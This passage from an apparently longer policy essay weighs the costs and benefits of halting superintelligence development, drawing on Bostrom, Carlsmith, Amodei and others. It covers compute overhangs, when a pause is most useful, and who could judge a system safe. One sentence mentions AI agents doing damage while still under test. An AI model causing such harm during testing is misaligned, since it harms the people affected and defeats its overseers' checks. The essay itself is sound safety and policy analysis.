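| 2.5% of people now alive (Bostrom's rate) | None | 9 years | About 20% |
| 0.75% of people now alive (current rate) | 10 years | 19 years | About 7% |
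| 0.1% chance of losing humanity's future | 29 years | 38 years | About 1% |

Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's death rate is too high, and the table shows how much this matters. Bostrom gets 2.5 percent by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years. But half the people alive are younger than about 31, so relatively few people will die in the next few years and many more will die later. The current death rate is better for judging a short delay, but over a long delay the rate would rise as people aged, so the 19 years in the second row is probably too many.

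The last row includes future people, so the relevant danger in waiting is that something other than AI destroys humanity in the meantime. Carlsmith puts this risk at 0.1 percent a year, slightly above an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. At that rate, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, which offsets part of any safety gained by waiting. Bostrom's 2003 figure of 10 million years was the value of a net reduction in risk, so a real delay would have to lower total risk after these other dangers are included.

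Even people who care greatly about future generations may have reason to end a halt before the risk reaches zero. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Doubts about the promised benefits strengthen the case for waiting longer. The rule of 0.75 points counts a death from old age as equal to a death in an AI disaster, which makes sense only if superintelligence would have given both people the same long future. If it would give only ten more years to those who would otherwise die this year, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, a year's delay would lose 0.075 years of life per person. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 points.

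A cure for aging that didn't need superintelligence would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom says that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, but better tools for biology could make it more likely.

The case for a halt depends most on how quickly research makes superintelligence safer, which nobody has measured. If each year of research removed only a hundredth of a 20 percent risk, the risk would fall by 0.2 percentage points a year. Someone who counts only living people and expects superintelligence to end death would find that too little to justify waiting, but someone who counts future generations would find it enough.

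### Whether a halt would store up a jump

Critics also warn of an overhang, a buildup of unused hardware or knowledge during a halt. If governments banned large training runs but let companies keep making chips and improving their methods, the first run after the ban could be far larger than any before it. The ban would have prevented the intermediate models that people could have gotten used to and safety researchers could have studied.

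The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers. Suppose each year for five years, methods become three times as efficient and chips perform 1.6 times as much computing per watt, as in the earlier estimates. A data center using the same power could then train a model with about 2,500 times as much effective compute. If the halt also stopped improvements in chips and slowed the improvement in methods to a factor of 1.5 a year, the increase would be less than eightfold.

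MIRI's draft treaty restricts both chips and research, so the overhang objection is much weaker against it than against a simple ban on large training runs. But restricting more research also makes the treaty harder to enforce and sacrifices more benefits.

An overhang also doesn't have to be used all at once. Governments could raise the limit on training tenfold, study the resulting models for a year, and then decide whether to raise it again. They would lose this option if the halt collapsed and every developer rushed to train the largest model it could.

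Even a sudden jump after a halt probably wouldn't bring superintelligence sooner than having no halt, since developers would mostly be catching up. But they would pass through the last and most dangerous stages faster. Whether that added risk outweighs the time gained depends on how much people learned during the halt.

### What anyone would do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been wasted, because researchers could have learned too little from the models of the day. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and would use an extra year or two to learn from them how to build AI well. He also wants the public to have more time to discuss how AI should be used.

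This is a reasonable change of mind, but it doesn't establish when to slow down. Researchers will presumably learn even more from next year's models, and more still from the models after that, so someone who always waits for a better model to study will never slow down. The time to stop is when the next model is too dangerous to build with what researchers know, and Amodei needs a way to tell when that is.

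A pause in 2023 might also have been worthwhile. Governments could have used the time to find out who owned the world's chips or to develop verification methods, neither of which requires a powerful model.

Bostrom would put most of the waiting near the end. Once developers have a system that is ready to become a superintelligence, he expects a "safety windfall", because researchers can test the real system and use its abilities in their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, before the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. In some, it is even worth speeding up the early stages to reach the windfall sooner.

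The risk is that the windfall arrives with the most dangerous system anyone has built. That system might do its damage while researchers were still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did, and pressure from rivals might keep the developer from pausing at that point.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a way to compare an early pause with a late one. Its model tracks a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, which grows through research and loses value as models become more capable. If *F* is the level of capability, the stock changes at the rate

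d*S*/d*t* = *σ*(*F*)*y*(*s*) − *d*(d*F*/d*t*)*S*.

In the first term, *s* is the share of effort that goes to safety, *y*(*s*) is the work that effort produces, and *σ*(*F*) is how much researchers learn from that work, which may increase when they have more capable models to study. The second term is the loss of old knowledge, at a rate set by the constant *d*. If *d* is ln 2, half of the old knowledge survives each unit of progress.

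For example, suppose a pause today would produce 10 units of knowledge, and the same pause one unit of progress later would produce 15. Only 5 of the first 10 units would still be useful by the later date, so the late pause looks three times as good. But until then, people would be using models without the protection the first 10 units could have provided. An early pause is better if those models are dangerous enough, and a late one is better if most of the danger comes at the end.

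A year or two is also much more than the companies have offered so far. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what Anthropic's measures would achieve. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei has proposed, would delay full automation by about two months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but even if they are several times too low, the delays would fall far short of a year.

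Lifland doesn't think a year or two would be enough. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate with China for a slowdown lasting many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he would stop the car instead.

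Carlsmith thinks restraint helps when developers would otherwise build the next generation of AI before they know how to make it safe. The first few years of a halt are probably the most valuable, because researchers can solve the easiest remaining problems then. Human researchers are few and slow, so he would have AI models do much of the alignment research, and a halt would have to leave them enough chips to do it. This is a large exception to the halt, since a model that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too.

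Yudkowsky and Soares would first use the time to try to make some people more intelligent, because they doubt that people are clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects any method that works on biological brains to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop it and apply it to people, who would then have to do the alignment research. A three-year halt is far too short for that plan, though it could be very useful for Carlsmith's.

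### How a halt would end

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes ending a halt once there is justified confidence that AI development can continue without a catastrophe. Someone has to decide when that is, and the 2025 statement doesn't specify who.

An AI company is a poor choice. Karpf points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Such a company has much to gain from deciding that its models are safe. Carlsmith prefers a regulator that builds no AI itself, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. That could work within one country, but the reluctance to share trade secrets mentioned earlier makes it harder between countries.

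Even an honest judge would have trouble assessing a system's safety from test results. In one of Bostrom's models, the chance that a system fails a safety test equals the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. A system with a 20 percent risk would pass three independent tests 51 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent risk would pass them 73 percent of the time. Three passes would rule out a very dangerous system but would barely help the judge distinguish between these two.

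The judge could demand much stronger evidence, such as a mathematical proof of safety. Carlsmith thinks this could be a mistake, because other dangers continue while people wait for the proof. He would weigh the advantages and disadvantages of continuing at each stage, and relax the standard if a secret project were catching up. That is sensible, but it gives any government that wants to restart a reason to exaggerate what its rivals are doing.

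A strict standard could make a temporary halt permanent, and *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that the chance of this is considerable. Bostrom describes one way it could happen without anyone choosing it. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, waiting another twenty years may always suit them, and a new group will then have the same reason to wait. Competition would normally prevent this, but a worldwide ban would remove the competition.

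For someone who counts only living people and accepts Bostrom's figures, a permanent ban is almost as bad as extinction, because it leaves people a life expectancy of 40 years instead of the 1,400 they would have if superintelligence arrived without causing extinction. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 5 percent but has a 10 percent chance of never ending. If we ignore deaths during the halt, it raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,200, so it is worthwhile. If the chance of its never ending is 20 percent, it lowers life expectancy to about 1,070 years and is a mistake.

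Someone who counts future generations has less to fear from a long ban, because the people still alive could change their minds and lift it. Bostrom's 2003 paper counts any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential disaster, even if everyone survives. But a century-long ban isn't permanent, and few laws in history have been impossible to repeal.

A halt could also end too early. A new president might withdraw from a treaty, or a government might discover a secret project and decide to race it. Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain a halt for decades, mainly because research on better methods would be so hard to stop, but he thinks a few years may be feasible. He therefore favors a series of checks, each of which developers must pass before taking the next step, over one long pause meant to solve everything. If such a system broke down after four years,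 researchers would at least have used that time to work on the models they had.

If only the leading company pauses, there is almost no risk of the pause becoming permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But if the company is only a few months ahead, the pause is also likely to be too short.
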